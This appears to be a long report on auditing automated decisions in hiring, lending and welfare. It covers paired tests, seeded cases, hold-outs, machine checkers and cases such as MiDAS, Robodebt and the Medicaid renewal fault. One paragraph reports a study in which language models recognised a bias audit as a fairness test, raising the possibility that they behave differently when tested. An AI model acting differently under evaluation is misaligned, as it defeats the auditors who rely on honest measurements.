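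Webster (2025), in *Fairness Is Not Enough*, tested eight widely used AI platforms, which were closer to what a recruiter might use. He first sent matched résumés and found racial and gender bias that varied with the job and the combination of race and gender. He then sent résumés that did not fit the job, and others with manipulated keywords. Several platforms that had seemed fairly unbiased failed to distinguish relevant from irrelevant experience. Software that scored résumés at random would also treat all groups alike on average, but it would reject many well-qualified people.

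Auditors can vary features other than race and sex. *Competence-Preserving Resume Perturbations Expose Presentation Sensitivity in LLM Screening* (2026) compared versions of the same résumé that presented the same qualifications differently. Changing the presentation reversed a large fraction of decisions, even for the models that were best at identifying strong candidates. The audit covered only models that anyone can download, not commercial screening products. *AI evaluators favor job applications written by certain AI models* (2026) found that this preference held regardless of the candidate's quality. An applicant could hardly notice either problem, because she sees the outcome of only one version of her application.

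### What paired tests miss

A paired test detects unequal treatment, so it misses errors that affect both applicants. In the invented example, the employer rejected both applicants in 300 pairs. If both applicants in 100 of those pairs deserved an interview, the employer made 200 wrongful rejections that McNemar's formula leaves out. Colorado's invalid income limit for Medicaid patients with cancer would have passed a paired test for race, because the software would have refused both patients in every pair.

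The pairs that received different decisions provide some evidence about errors. If two applications are equivalent under the rules, and the rules allow only one right answer, at least one of the decisions must be wrong. If the 500 pairs had been benefit claims, the 60 such pairs would mean that at least 60 of the 1,000 decisions, or 6 per cent, were wrong. This reasoning is weaker for hiring, since an employer with one interview slot left may properly reject one of two equal candidates.

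A name is also a weak signal of a person's identity. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) cites one study in which models made racist decisions based on dialect alone, and another in which the prose of résumés still revealed applicants' identity after researchers had removed identifying details. An auditor who changes only the name would miss bias triggered by dialect or writing style.

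Pooling the results can also hide bias. Bommasani and colleagues had records of 4 million real applications to 156 employers, all assessed by one vendor's software. They used a standard from US employment law, under which a selection rate below 80 per cent of the most successful group's rate is a warning sign. The vendor's results looked acceptable overall, but when the researchers examined each position separately, they found that 26 per cent of applications from Black applicants had gone to positions that failed the standard for Black applicants. An auditor who spread 500 pairs of test applications over 500 jobs would see only the average.

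Software may also behave differently when it is being tested. Vohra and Ravikiran sometimes asked the models to rank four copies of the same application under different names, and the models ranked them equal every time. When the researchers asked in a separate session what the request had been for, the models usually described it as a fairness or bias test. The models also ranked four copies equal when the only difference was a hobby, so these results don't prove that they were hiding a preference.

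To disguise the test, the researchers mixed applicants of different quality and balanced the names across many requests. Only 2 per cent of the models' responses then identified it as a fairness test without being asked. In these rankings, being listed first raised a candidate by about 0.11 places, at least as much as any name did. An auditor who always listed the candidate with the white-sounding name first could mistake this order effect for racial bias.

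Vohra and Ravikiran also planted artificial disparities in some rankings to test whether their method could detect them. It measured a disparity of 0.50 as 0.48, but could not reliably distinguish one of 0.10 from zero. An auditor who reports finding no bias should therefore also report the smallest bias her method could have detected.

Paired tests that use false applications waste the time of innocent people and work only if those people have not consented, as Sandvig and colleagues acknowledge. They think important findings can justify this, but not every study meets that standard. In 2001 a business professor at Columbia University sent New York restaurants letters that falsely claimed their food had poisoned him, and the owners of two dozen restaurants sued. The risks are greater with public benefits, because a private researcher who invents a claim and receives money may be committing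 fraud, even if she intends to return it.

### Seeded cases

Government auditors can sometimes submit fake applications that would get a private researcher prosecuted. GAO, Congress's auditing office, applied for subsidised health insurance for fictitious people. According to GAO's *Patient Protection And Affordable Care Act* (2025), the federal insurance marketplace approved all four applicants for 2024 and nearly all of those for 2025.

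The Washington Times reported that the marketplace first approved 19 of 20 applications for 2025 and later cancelled one because the applicant had not sent the requested documents. The other 18 still had cover in September 2025, at a cost of more than $10,000 a month in tax credits, according to Axios' *Obamacare exchanges vulnerable to fraud* (2025). In one of the 2024 cases, the marketplace accepted an income estimate on the basis of documents that GAO had never sent.

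Nobody would have appealed these wrongful grants. If a file recorded that the applicant had sent proof of income, a reviewer who read only the file might also have missed the error.

GAO warns that its results cannot be generalised to everyone enrolled through the marketplace. The results indicate how easily a fake application can get through, but not how many people send one. Suppose 90 per cent of fake applications succeed. Successful frauds would then make up 0.09 per cent of all applications if one in 1,000 is fake, and 1.8 per cent if one in 50 is.

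An agency can run seeded cases through its own software without deceiving anybody. The test writer should start from the law, not the code, and write cases on both sides of every boundary. For example, the three-month limit on food stamps for unemployed adults has six exceptions, so the writer would need seven cases, one for each exception and one to which none applies. If a programmer had coded the limit without the exceptions, the software would wrongly refuse six of the seven. Because the exceptions interact, the agency might prefer to test all 64 combinations (2^6), which a computer could do in moments.

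A random sample can easily miss a faulty rule that affects few people. One well-chosen seeded case will expose it every time, but only if somebody thinks to write it. The programmers who translated the rules are the wrong people to write it, since they would probably repeat any misreading. Seeded cases also do not show how often an error affects real claimants, because the test writer chose the cases.

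The agency should use the live system or an exact copy, and mark the test cases so that it pays nothing on them and leaves them out of its statistics. If it types the facts straight into the program, it tests only the coded rules. Somebody has to fill in the form on the website to find out whether it lets a grandmother apply for her grandchild.

Seeded cases can also test the staff who approve the software's recommendations. Suppose an agency slips 50 wrong recommendations into its caseworkers' queues and the caseworkers correct 10. They catch an estimated 20 per cent of such errors (95 per cent confidence interval 11 to 33 per cent). An agency with that result could hardly claim that human review makes its software safe.

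### Prospective benchmarking

Seeded cases cover only situations that somebody has imagined. An agency can compare software with staff on real cases by using a hold-out, a randomly chosen set of live cases that it decides by another method. In 2020 the law professors David Freeman Engstrom and Daniel Ho proposed that government agencies do this whenever they adopt an AI tool, and called the idea prospective benchmarking. Staff would keep deciding a random share of cases without the tool, and the agency would compare the results.

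One example is Insight, a program that helps Social Security staff find mistakes in disability decisions. The agency could switch it off for a random set of cases and see whether the decisions got worse. Without random selection, such comparisons can mislead. When the same agency tested a policy of grouping similar cases together, it compared branches that had volunteered with branches that had refused. Any difference in results may have come from keener managers at the branches that volunteered.

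The invented benefits agency, which makes 200,000 decisions a year, could have staff decide 4,000 of them. The software would process the same cases without anyone seeing its results. Suppose staff refuse 600 claims, the software would have refused 720, and they disagree about 320 cases. The software alone would have refused 220 of these, and staff alone refused the other 100.

A separate panel decides the 320 cases without knowing who reached which answer, because the software's higher refusal rate does not establish that it is wrong. Suppose the panel agrees with the staff in 200 cases and with the software in 120. The software then made 80 more errors than the staff in 4,000 cases, a difference of 2 percentage points, give or take 0.9. Across all 200,000 decisions, that would be about 4,000 extra errors a year, which the agency could find out without any appeals. The panel would still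 have to review a sample of the cases on which staff and software agreed, because both may have made the same mistake.

Engstrom and Ho see other advantages. If the agency keeps the hold-out going, it can notice when the tool gets worse because claimants or the economy have changed. It can hold a contractor to a standard of accuracy even if the contractor keeps its code secret. Its staff also continue to practise deciding cases themselves.

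Engstrom and Ho acknowledge several weaknesses in hold-out comparisons. Staff who have used a tool for years may look only for the problems it flags, so some of the comparison group should have learned the job before the tool was introduced. Staff who fear for their jobs may take unusual care over the hold-out cases to make the tool look bad, while those who like it may decide as they expect it would. If the tool is better, people whose cases are in the hold-out get worse decisions for the sake of the comparison. This harm is easiest to justify when the tool is new and nobody knows whether it is better. They did not settle how large the hold-out should be or how long it should last.

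### Outcomes that nobody observes

The panel could settle the disputed benefit claims because eligibility depends on facts that already exist. A lender or employer, however, has to predict what an applicant will do. If a lender refuses a woman a loan, nobody finds out whether she would have repaid it. Researchers call this the selective-labels problem, because the data contain outcomes ("labels") only for people whom earlier decisions selected.

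A bad rule can prevent an organisation from collecting the evidence that would contradict it. Suppose a lender's software wrongly treats people with short credit histories as bad risks. It refuses them all, so none of them can repay a loan, and the lender's records contain nothing that contradicts the rule. Retraining the software on those records is unlikely to correct the mistake.

A hold-out can partly solve the problem. *Problem Solving*, an opinion piece from the American Association for Physician Leadership, suggests dividing job applicants into two random groups. A hiring algorithm assesses both groups but decides only for one, while recruiters decide for the other. If the recruiters hire candidates whom the algorithm ranked low and those candidates do well in the job, the algorithm was wrong about them. But recruiters do not hire at random. They may choose low-ranked candidates who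 impressed them in an interview, and these may be better than low-ranked candidates in general. The test also doesn't show how candidates rejected by both the algorithm and the recruiters would have performed.

Approving a small random share of would-be refusals avoids this bias. Suppose the lender refuses 10,000 applicants a year, half of them because of a short credit history. It earns $400 on a loan that the borrower repays and loses $3,000 on one that she doesn't, so a loan is worth making if the risk of default is below 11.8 per cent (400/3,400). The lender draws 100 applicants at random from each half and gives them their loans:

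| Reason for the original refusal | Loans made | Defaults | Profit or loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short credit history | 100 | 5 (5%) | $23,000 profit |
| Other reasons | 100 | 25 (25%) | $45,000 loss |
| All | 200 | 30 (15%) | $22,000 loss |

Refusing these people was right on average, since 15 per cent of them defaulted, but refusing those with short credit histories was a mistake. Only 5 per cent of that group defaulted, and even the top of the 95 per cent confidence interval, 11.2 per cent, is below the break-even point. The lender could expect to earn about $1.15 million a year by approving all 5,000 such applicants, and the experiment that showed this cost it $22,000.

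Random approval may also harm the borrowers. Thirty of the 200 defaulted, and some of them might have been better off being refused than being pursued for the debt. The lender could reduce the harm by making smaller loans or writing off the debts, although borrowers who knew about the write-offs might repay less often. It could also select only from applicants who narrowly missed the cut-off, but it would then learn little about the rest. Random approval can't be used at all for some jobs. An airline, for example, can't test its judgement by hiring pilots it believes are incompetent.

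People may also object that a lottery treats equal applicants unequally. For loans, this objection seems weak to the extent that the lender would otherwise have refused everyone in the draw, since those who lose are then no worse off. It is stronger for jobs, because a candidate hired at random may take the place of somebody who ranked higher.

A benefits agency rarely needs such an experiment, because it can investigate whether a refused claimant was eligible without paying her first. It also usually has no legal power to pay somebody it believes is ineligible.

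In the 2000s, a South African lender ran an experiment of this kind with the economists Dean Karlan and Jonathan Zinman. It asked its loan officers to reconsider a random share of the applicants it had narrowly refused. Interest was about 200 per cent a year, yet the reconsidered applicants were on average better off afterwards than those who were not reconsidered, and there was some evidence that the loans made money. The company had therefore probably been refusing some people it could have lent to at a profit. However, the loan officers could still say no, and the experiment included only near misses, so it could not show how applicants further below the cut-off would have repaid.

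## Checking every decision by machine

A random sample of 400 files leaves 189,600 of the invented benefits agency's uncontested decisions unread. A computer could check all 190,000. Auditors can write the legal rules as a second program and rerun every case through it, or have a statistical or language model flag the decisions that look doubtful.

### Writing the rules a second time

To rerun the agency's decisions, lawyers and programmers who did not build its software write the rules as code, working directly from the law. They put each claimant's recorded facts through this code and list every case where the result differs from the agency's decision.

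A mismatch may mean that the agency's code contains a faulty rule, that the auditors misread the statute, or that the law allows both answers. Auditors must investigate to find out which, but they need not read every file. Each program applies its rules the same way every time, so mismatches come in groups. Suppose that 6,000 of the 190,000 decisions mismatch, and that 5,700 of those trace back to eight rules. Auditors could read ten files from each group to find the cause, then read the other 300 one by one. A faulty rule that affected 380 people would appear as 380 mismatches with the same cause, whereas a random sample of 300 decisions would probably miss it.

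*Catala* (2021) describes a programming language designed for law. Its developers used it to write the rules for French family benefits, which depend on the number of dependent children, in about 1,500 lines, including the text of the law. Their results matched those of the government's online simulator. According to *Grading Executable Legal Rules Against Independent Records* (2026), the results differed from those of OpenFisca, an open-source model of French taxes and benefits that had left out a rule. The government's simulator had no option for a child in the care of social services, so the developers could not compare results for those children.

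The second program is useful only if the people who write it read the law for themselves. *A Modern Compiler for the French Tax Code* (2020) presents new software for running the French tax administration's coded rules. The software passed all 476 usable tests that the administration's lawyers had written for 2018. This is good evidence that it runs the rules correctly. But the rules are still the administration's, so if an official misread the statute when writing one, the software will repeat the mistake unless a test happens to cover it.

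Most earlier projects have a similar weakness. *Grading Executable Legal Rules Against Independent Records* found that these projects compared their code with the administration's own code, a calculator, the coded rules themselves or a single official outcome. None compared it with independent records of real outcomes under successive versions of a law. Auditors need that comparison because they have to judge each decision by the law in force when it was made. The VA's burial software went wrong because nobody had updated its rules when the law changed.

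A rerun also repeats any factual mistake in the file. Some rules require a judgement, such as whether someone is available for work, and for these the auditors can only code what the caseworker concluded.

### Household renewals in Medicaid

Auditors can also check a rule without rerunning any cases. In 2023 such a check exposed a fault in how 29 US states renewed Medicaid coverage.

Federal rules require a state to first try to renew each person's coverage using data it already holds, which officials call an ex parte renewal. The state may send a form only if those data are insufficient, and people who do not return it can lose their coverage. Congress suspended most removals during the pandemic, and states resumed them from April 2023.

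When renewing Medicaid, many states' software checked the eligibility of whole households instead of individuals. A mother with two children might have an income of 180 per cent of the federal poverty level. In most states the limit for adults like her is 133 per cent or lower, while the median limit for children is 255 per cent, according to *Requirements to Conduct Medicaid and CHIP Renewal at the Individual Level* (2023), a letter from CMS, the federal agency that oversees Medicaid. The state should have renewed the children's cover and asked only about the mother. Instead the software sent a form covering all three, and if she did not return it, all three lost their cover.

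The US Digital Service (USDS), a team of technologists in the federal government, found the fault while helping states to renew more people automatically, not while looking for breaches of the law. Farrell, in *Lessons from Pandemic Medicaid Automation for Work Requirements*, recalls that Pennsylvania renewed less than 5 per cent of people this way in July 2023 and Oregon 86 per cent. Farrell's team worked with policy staff and the vendors who ran the systems to go through the rules as the software applied them and trace where enrollees dropped out. One mistake they had to correct was multiplying quarterly income by 12 to get yearly income.

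According to USDS's *Individual/household determinations*, the team found the household fault in several states' systems while giving this help. CMS then wrote to every state on 30 August 2023, ordering them to test their renewal logic. It told states with the fault to pause the affected removals and restore people's cover from the date they lost it. A state that could not quickly work out which members of a household were affected had to reinstate all of them.

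In September the government announced that nearly 500,000 people in 30 states would regain cover (American Hospital Association [AHA], 2023). GAO's *Medicaid Eligibility* later reported lower figures, with the fault in 29 states and roughly 420,000 people losing cover in 28 of them. The other state fixed its system before anyone lost cover. CMS officials told GAO that all 420,000 had their cover back by January 2024.

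CMS itself had missed the fault. The Nevada Independent quotes the head of the state Medicaid directors' association, who wrote that some states had worked with CMS to certify their systems without anyone pointing out the problem. *Breaking News* (2023), from CCF, a health policy centre at Georgetown University, argues that the fault had been causing wrongful removals for a decade.

Some states did not know they were breaking the rule. Illinois officials told GAO that they had not understood federal guidance to require a separate check for each person, and they had programmed their system accordingly. If auditors had written a second program from those officials' account of the rule, it would have produced the same results as the first.

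An outsider might have noticed the fault from totals alone. Children's income limits are higher, so a state should automatically renew a larger share of children than of adults. Georgetown CCF points out that equal rates suggest the state is checking whole households rather than each person. This test requires the state to publish separate figures for children.

CMS relied on states to check themselves, and Florida and Texas both attested that they were checking individuals correctly, according to Georgetown CCF's *CMS Takes Swift Action to Require States to Address Medicaid Auto-Renewal Errors* (2023). Even if they were right, their attestations covered only one rule. Outside groups alerted CMS to other problems in Texas, and CMS found that about 100,000 eligible people there had lost coverage because of system errors. Some had returned their forms, but the system had not processed them.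 In California, a defect kept about 175,000 people on Medicaid who should have been removed.

Once a team knows which rule is wrong, it can rerun cases to find the people affected. USDS recommends loading a month's real cases into a separate copy of the system, listing everyone the system would wrongly remove, and renewing those people before the real run. According to a CMS bulletin, all states must now assess their systems and comply with the federal renewal rules by 31 December 2026. They will have less help this time because, as Farrell notes, USDS no longer exists in the form that did this work.

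### Flagging doubtful decisions

When a decision depends on judgement or on pages of medical evidence, auditors may not be able to write the rules as code. They can instead use a model to pick out decisions that look wrong. The best-documented example in government is Insight, SSA's program for checking disability decisions.

Ho and colleagues described Insight in 2021, software that returned more than 30 kinds of warning about draft decisions uploaded by staff. Some warnings pointed to simple errors, such as a citation of a regulation that does not exist. Others pointed to contradictions, such as a draft finding that a claimant could do a certain job but also that she had an impairment that ruled it out. Staff could correct the draft before the claimant received it. The Appeals Council's staff used the same software on cases they were reviewing.

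Insight checked only the draft decision, not the medical records behind it, so it could not detect when a consistent draft had left out a doctor's letter. It also never checked the cases of people who accepted their first refusal, because those cases did not reach a hearing.

SSA found that errors and processing times fell where staff adopted Insight. But Ho and colleagues noted that nobody had rigorously evaluated the tool, and SSA's inspector general had recommended in 2019 that the agency develop measures of its effect. Keener staff may have adopted it first, which could explain the improvement. This was the situation in 2021, and SSA may have since changed or dropped Insight.

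A more recent proposal is to check every hiring decision for bias. Barach (2026), in *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring*, in effect turns each real applicant into a paired test. The auditor takes an application, changes the features that reveal race, sex or age to those of the favoured group, and has the employer's software score it again. The change in score is

Δ = s(x) − s(x′)

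where s(x) is the score of the real application and s(x′) is the score of the altered one. The method flags the decision if the two scores fall on different sides of the cut-off. This takes two runs of the software per applicant, so an auditor could cover every decision cheaply if the employer gave her access.

Barach had no hiring data and tested the method on two public datasets that researchers often use to study fairness. One, Adult, contains census records, and Barach treated an income above $50,000 as a successful application. The other, COMPAS, contains risk scores for criminal defendants. Barach trained a simple model on each dataset as a stand-in for the hiring software.

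In the Adult data, the method flagged 8 per cent of decisions. In 0.9 per cent of all decisions, or about 130 of 14,653, the software had rejected someone it would have accepted with the altered features. Barach reports that reviewers who read the 5 per cent of files with the largest changes in score would find 55 per cent of these people, compared with 6 per cent if they picked files at random. This comparison understates the method's usefulness, because the method has already calculated both scores for everyone and could list all of these people.

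These figures are weaker validation than they appear, because Barach counts a decision as biased if the method's own test reverses it. No human reviewer judged whether the rejected people deserved to succeed. The method also misses bias that works through features it does not change, such as education and working hours. When Barach reversed every flagged decision, women's success rate rose from 8 to 45 per cent of men's, well below the 80 per cent standard in US employment law.

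The explanations can be incomplete too. In one example, changing the applicant's features raised her score by 38.1 points, but the three factors in the explanation added up to only 21.5. The explanation comes from a simplified copy of the scoring model, so a rejected applicant who relied on it would learn little more than half of what counted against her.

### When the checker repeats the error

The main objection to machine checking is that a checker may make the same mistakes as the software it checks, especially if the two share training data or assumptions. For example, a model trained on Colorado's past Medicaid decisions would have learned that cancer patients above a certain income do not qualify, so it would not have flagged the refusals.

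Suppose the invented agency's software is wrong in 9,500 of its 190,000 uncontested decisions. A checker that is wrong in 5 per cent of cases, independently of the software, would repeat about 475 of those errors and expose the other 9,025. If the checker instead repeated half of them, it would expose only 4,750. The agency would see fewer mismatches and might conclude that its software was more accurate.

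Programs written by different people can still fail on the same cases, because some parts of a problem are hard for everyone. In 1986 the computer scientists John Knight and Nancy Leveson reported on 27 versions of a program that people at two universities had written independently from the same specification. In a million tests, each version rarely failed, but several failed on the same test far more often than would happen by chance.

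Language models share mistakes as well. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared hundreds of models on standard test questions. On one set, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time on average. Two models choosing at random among three wrong options would match a third of the time.

Using a checker from another company may not help. Kim and colleagues found that one model from Google and one from a company called Writer were both wrong on about 22 per cent of the questions in one set, and gave the same wrong answer to more than 99 per cent of those. They knew of no published connection between the two models. They also found that more accurate models share more of their errors, so an agency that upgrades both its software and its checker may lose some of the benefit of having two. Shashwat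 Goel and colleagues found the same trend in 2025, and also found that language models acting as judges give higher marks to models whose mistakes resemble their own.

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) also found that models share mistakes. Models that got a legal question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87 per cent of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 per cent of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 per cent. At least one model was right on 98.4 per cent of questions, but an auditor who doesn't already know the answer can't tell which model to believe. The vote did worse than the best model partly because weaker models could outvote it, so the 87 per cent figure is better evidence of shared mistakes than the vote's lower score.

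*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared three models' forecasts on 568 questions and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors. It cites a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. Forecasts probably overstate how correlated models' errors would be on benefit decisions, since an unlikely event will make every sensible forecaster wrong in the same direction. By contrast, a checker could look up whether somebody earned too much last month.

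None of these studies tested a checker on real benefit decisions, where it could repeat a larger or smaller share of the software's errors than the studies found. An agency can probably reduce that share by giving the checker different evidence from the software's. If the software relied on what a claimant typed into a form, the checker could use her employer's wage records. But the agency will not know how many errors the checker has missed until people review some of the decisions it agreed with.

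### Correcting the machine's count with a random sample

Auditors can have a model check every case and use human reviewers to measure how far its count is off. In 2023 Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues published a general version of this approach, which they called prediction-powered inference. For an error rate, the formula is

E = F − (f − h)

where F is the share of all cases that the model flags, f is the share it flags in a random sample, and h is the share of the same sample that human reviewers find wrong.

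Suppose the model flags 6 per cent of the agency's 190,000 uncontested decisions. In a random sample of 400, it flags 28 (7 per cent), while the reviewers find 20 errors (5 per cent). The share it flags in the sample is 2 points too high, so subtracting 2 points from 6 per cent gives a corrected estimate of 4 per cent, or 7,600 wrong decisions.

The model flagged 7 per cent of the sample but only 6 per cent of all cases, so the reviewers probably found more errors than they would have in a typical sample. The corrected estimate is therefore lower than their own 5 per cent.

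How much the model helps depends on whether it flags the same cases that the reviewers find wrong. Suppose that 16 of the 20 errors are among the 28 flagged cases:

| Sampled cases | Reviewers find wrong | Reviewers find right | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged by the model | 16 | 12 | 28 |
| Not flagged | 4 | 368 | 372 |
| All | 20 | 380 | 400 |

The margin of error is then just under 2 points, barely better than the 2.1 points from the sample alone. If only 8 of the errors were among the flagged cases, the margin would be 2.8 points, and the auditors would get a more precise estimate by ignoring the model.

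Auditors can get a more precise estimate from the same sample by treating flagged and unflagged decisions separately. Of the 28 flagged decisions in the sample, 16 were wrong, which suggests about 6,500 errors among all 11,400 decisions the model flagged. Of the 372 unflagged decisions, 4 were wrong, which suggests about 1,900 errors among the other 178,600. The total is about 8,400 errors, or 4.4 per cent of all decisions, with a margin of error of roughly 1.5 percentage points.

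This is also why the sample must include unflagged cases. More than half of the flagged files contain errors, compared with about one in a hundred of the rest. But reviewers who read only the flagged files would find at most 6,500 errors, or 3.4 per cent of all decisions, and would not know how many the model had missed. If a checker repeated all the software's errors, it would flag none of them, and these reviewers would report an error rate of zero.

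The auditors can still sample flagged files at a higher rate, as long as they weight the results to correct for it. They should settle on the model before drawing the sample, because a model adjusted to fit the 400 sampled files would look more accurate on them than on the rest. The reviewers should not know which files the model flagged, or they may check those more closely and pass the others too easily.

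Even a well-run combination of machine checks and sampling would leave most of the people affected by unflagged errors unidentified. The agency could review all 11,400 flagged decisions and correct about 6,500 errors. It could estimate that the unflagged decisions contained 1,900 more, with a 95 per cent interval from about 750 to 4,900, but it could identify only the four affected people whose files happened to be in the sample.

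## Cases in which mass errors went largely unchallenged

Agencies rarely run the audits described so far, and most of what the public knows about large automated errors comes from investigations that began after the damage was done. Official reports from Michigan, Australia and the United Kingdom describe agencies that accused people of fraud, billed them for debts or stopped their payments. In each case, a fairly small check could have exposed the error much earlier.

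### Michigan's fraud accusations

In October 2013, Michigan's unemployment agency began using a system called MiDAS to process claims and look for fraud. Bridge Michigan reports that the state designed it to operate without human oversight. Between late 2013 and mid-2015, MiDAS flagged 53,633 cases of fraud, according to Michigan Public's *State review* (2016).

It is unclear how many of the accused appealed. In *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics*, a federal lawsuit over the system, claimants alleged that when MiDAS found a discrepancy, it sent a multiple-choice questionnaire and allowed ten days for an answer. Many people never replied, they said, because the questionnaire often went to an online account they had stopped checking when their benefits ended. If no answer came, the software allegedly classified the case as fraud. Anyone who missed the questionnaire would probably also miss the fraud finding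 if it went to the same account, and the time to appeal would run out.

The best-known error rate for MiDAS, 93 per cent, covers only some of the accusations. By late 2016 the agency had reviewed 22,427 cases that the software had decided alone, and had reversed 20,965 of them. It had not yet rechecked the other 31,206 accusations, so anywhere from 39 to 97 per cent of the total could have been wrong.

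The agency then reviewed about 28,000 more cases. By May 2017 it had reversed 47.5 per cent of those it had reviewed that year, according to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017). If that share held for all the cases that the first review left out, about 36,000 accusations, two-thirds of the total, were wrong. Bridge Michigan puts the number of people wrongly flagged at 40,000.

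One warning came in 2015, when claimants and a trade union sued the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency. But the agency did not finish its review of fraud cases until August 2017, nearly four years after MiDAS began. It was then refunding more than $20.8 million, according to its announcement, *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017).

Almost any random sample would have exposed errors this common. If 93 per cent of the software's own accusations were wrong, a reviewer who pulled five of them at random had less than one chance in half a million of finding all five correct. But she would have had to check each file for evidence of deliberate deception. If she had checked only whether the claimant answered the questionnaire in time, she might have approved all five.

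### Robodebt

Australia's Department of Human Services used a crude calculation to recover supposed overpayments from many people on welfare. The scheme, later known as Robodebt, began as a pilot in 2015. Australian benefits depend on what a person earns each fortnight, but the scheme took people's annual income from the tax office and, if they did not supply better figures, spread it evenly over the year.

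Suppose a woman earns A$26,000 in the first half of the year and nothing in the second half, when she claims benefits for 13 fortnights. Averaging her income over the year gives A$1,000 a fortnight. If the benefit is A$500 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for each dollar earned above A$100 (these rates are invented), the software calculates that she should have received only A$50 a fortnight. It bills her A$5,850, although she owes nothing. To disprove the debt, she has to find payslips that may be several years old.

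The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) described an "extremely rigid" set of business rules that could take only predefined actions, and did not blame sophisticated software (quoted in iTnews, *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body*). The department wrongly recovered more than A$750 million from 381,000 people, according to The New Daily (2023).

The share of people who sought a review is unclear, and some could not have done so. When the government dropped nearly 200,000 open investigations in October 2022, it had told about 124,000 people that they were under review. It had apparently not told the other 73,000, or 37 per cent.

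Some people did contest their debts, and won. In 2017 Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that reviews welfare decisions, ruled against debts based on averaged income, and other members decided similar cases the same way. According to the Royal Commission's account, relayed in the Canberra Times' *Like reading your own obituary*, the department neither appealed against these rulings nor changed its method. An appeal would have taken the cases to the tribunal's second tier, where decisions become public. Without one, outsiders could not read the rulings or find out how many there were.

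The rulings did not circulate widely even within the department. The official who ran its internal reviews told the inquiry that she had never read a key 2017 ruling, according to The New Daily's *Official never read key robodebt ruling* (2023).

Under Robodebt, the department could treat each tribunal ruling as settling only one person's dispute and keep sending the same kind of bill to everybody else. The complaints otherwise worked as McCubbins and Schwartz expected of a "fire alarm", but they did not bring in an overseer. The scheme continued until 2019, when the government had to accept that it was unlawful. A federal judge later said that the hardship could have been avoided if the government had heeded the tribunal's decisions, or had appealed them so that a court could settle the question. *Learning from merits review*, a Commonwealth Ombudsman guide for agencies, quotes this passage.

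The cheapest audit would have been a count of tribunal rulings by legal ground, because the department already held every decision. If several tribunal members reject the same calculation, somebody senior has to defend it in court or stop using it. Reviewing a random sample of debts could have worked even before the first ruling, but only if reviewers asked employers what they had paid each fortnight, as investigators in US unemployment insurance might. They would have quickly found the difference between those payments and the averaged income. Reviewers who followed the department's policy would have averaged the income again and arrived at the same debt.

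### Cancelled payments for Australian job seekers

While the Robodebt inquiry was still under way, another Australian system was cancelling payments unlawfully. The Targeted Compliance Framework, introduced in 2018, penalises job seekers who persistently miss required activities such as interviews and job applications. At first the law required officials to reduce or cancel these people's payments. A 2022 law required a human decision-maker to consider each person's circumstances before doing so.

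The software did not change when the law changed. Between April 2022 and July 2024, it automatically cancelled the payments of 964 people, according to AAP's *Welfare recipient payments were unlawfully cancelled*. Another 45 people lost payments automatically under a different section of the law.

It is also unclear how many of them appealed, but appeals were unlikely to reveal this fault. A man who receives a cancellation letter after missing three appointments can check whether he missed them. To see what was wrong, he would have to know that the law had recently changed and that nobody had considered his circumstances. He would probably never reach the stage that Felstiner and colleagues called "naming", in which a person recognizes that he has been injured.

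Government staff were the first to tell the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about Australian federal agencies, that cancellations of income support payments might be unlawful. His *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* records that employment department staff briefed his office on 27 November 2024, nine days before ACOSS, the national body for welfare charities, raised the same concern. Austaxpolicy's *Commonwealth Ombudsman finds cancellation of income support payments under target compliance framework* summarises his conclusion, published in 2025, that the cancellations were not lawful.

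All 964 cancellations lacked the step that the law required, but it is unclear how many people would have kept their payments if an official had considered their circumstances. Similarly, nearly every grant of the VA's survivor benefits had a legal defect, but only about 5 per cent had a payment error.

A random sample of all welfare decisions would probably have missed these cancellations, which came to about 35 a month in a national system. A tester could have found the error on the day the new law took effect by entering one invented case, a job seeker with repeated absences and a good excuse. The software would have cancelled the payment when it should have referred the case to a person. The VA could have found the error in its burial software the same way in January 2023, when the burial law changed but the software still applied the old rules.

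The government commissioned a comparison of the software with the law only later. *Compliance tech automated unlawful payment cancellations* reports that the consultancy Deloitte found the system's logic did not match the policy or the intent of the legislation.

### Child benefit and travel records

HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), the UK tax authority, pays Child Benefit to about 6.9 million families. People who move abroad usually lose the right to it, but HMRC may not contact them until the child turns 16, so it can keep paying them for years. In 2024 HMRC began looking for these people by matching claimants to Home Office records of airline passengers. *HMRC's use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026), a report by the National Audit Office, which audits public spending, describes how the project went wrong.

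The checks worked well at first. HMRC sent the Home Office details of a random sample of 200,000 claimants, and 4,262 appeared to have been out of the country for at least 12 weeks. Experienced staff removed those whose payroll records indicated that they still had a job in Britain. HMRC then suspended payments to 3,656 people and asked them to prove that they lived in the UK. It judged 2,245 of them, or 1.1 per cent of the sample, ineligible. At that rate, about 77,000 families would be ineligible nationally.

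HMRC was pleased that 61 per cent of its enquiries had found an ineligible claimant, compared with 50 per cent in its other Child Benefit checks. But it had also suspended payments to 1,411 people who were entitled to them.

When HMRC expanded the project in August 2025, it dropped the initial payroll check because it thought the temporary staff were too inexperienced to do it. The Home Office also searched five years of travel records instead of one, which HMRC noticed only after the rollout had begun. The matches now included parents who had cancelled a trip, had flown out and come home by ferry, or had been abroad before the child was born. A family that flew out of Belfast and returned through Dublin could appear never to have come back.

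HMRC told the auditors that it had not used automated decision-making, since staff suspended each payment. But the staff's early checks removed only 5 per cent of the matches, and all 23,794 enquiries in the group began with a suspension. The matches therefore in effect determined whose payments stopped, at least for a time.

Claimants had a month to prove their case. Those who had travelled to a country in the European Economic Area, probably the majority of claimants, received a 14-page form with 73 questions. HMRC handled more than 22,500 calls about the project by February 2026, but formal complaints about Child Benefit did not rise. By April 2026, HMRC had paid compensation to 51 people, fewer than one in 250 of those whose benefit it had wrongly suspended. When the auditors asked about claimants' experience, HMRC pointed to the low numbers of complaints and payouts.

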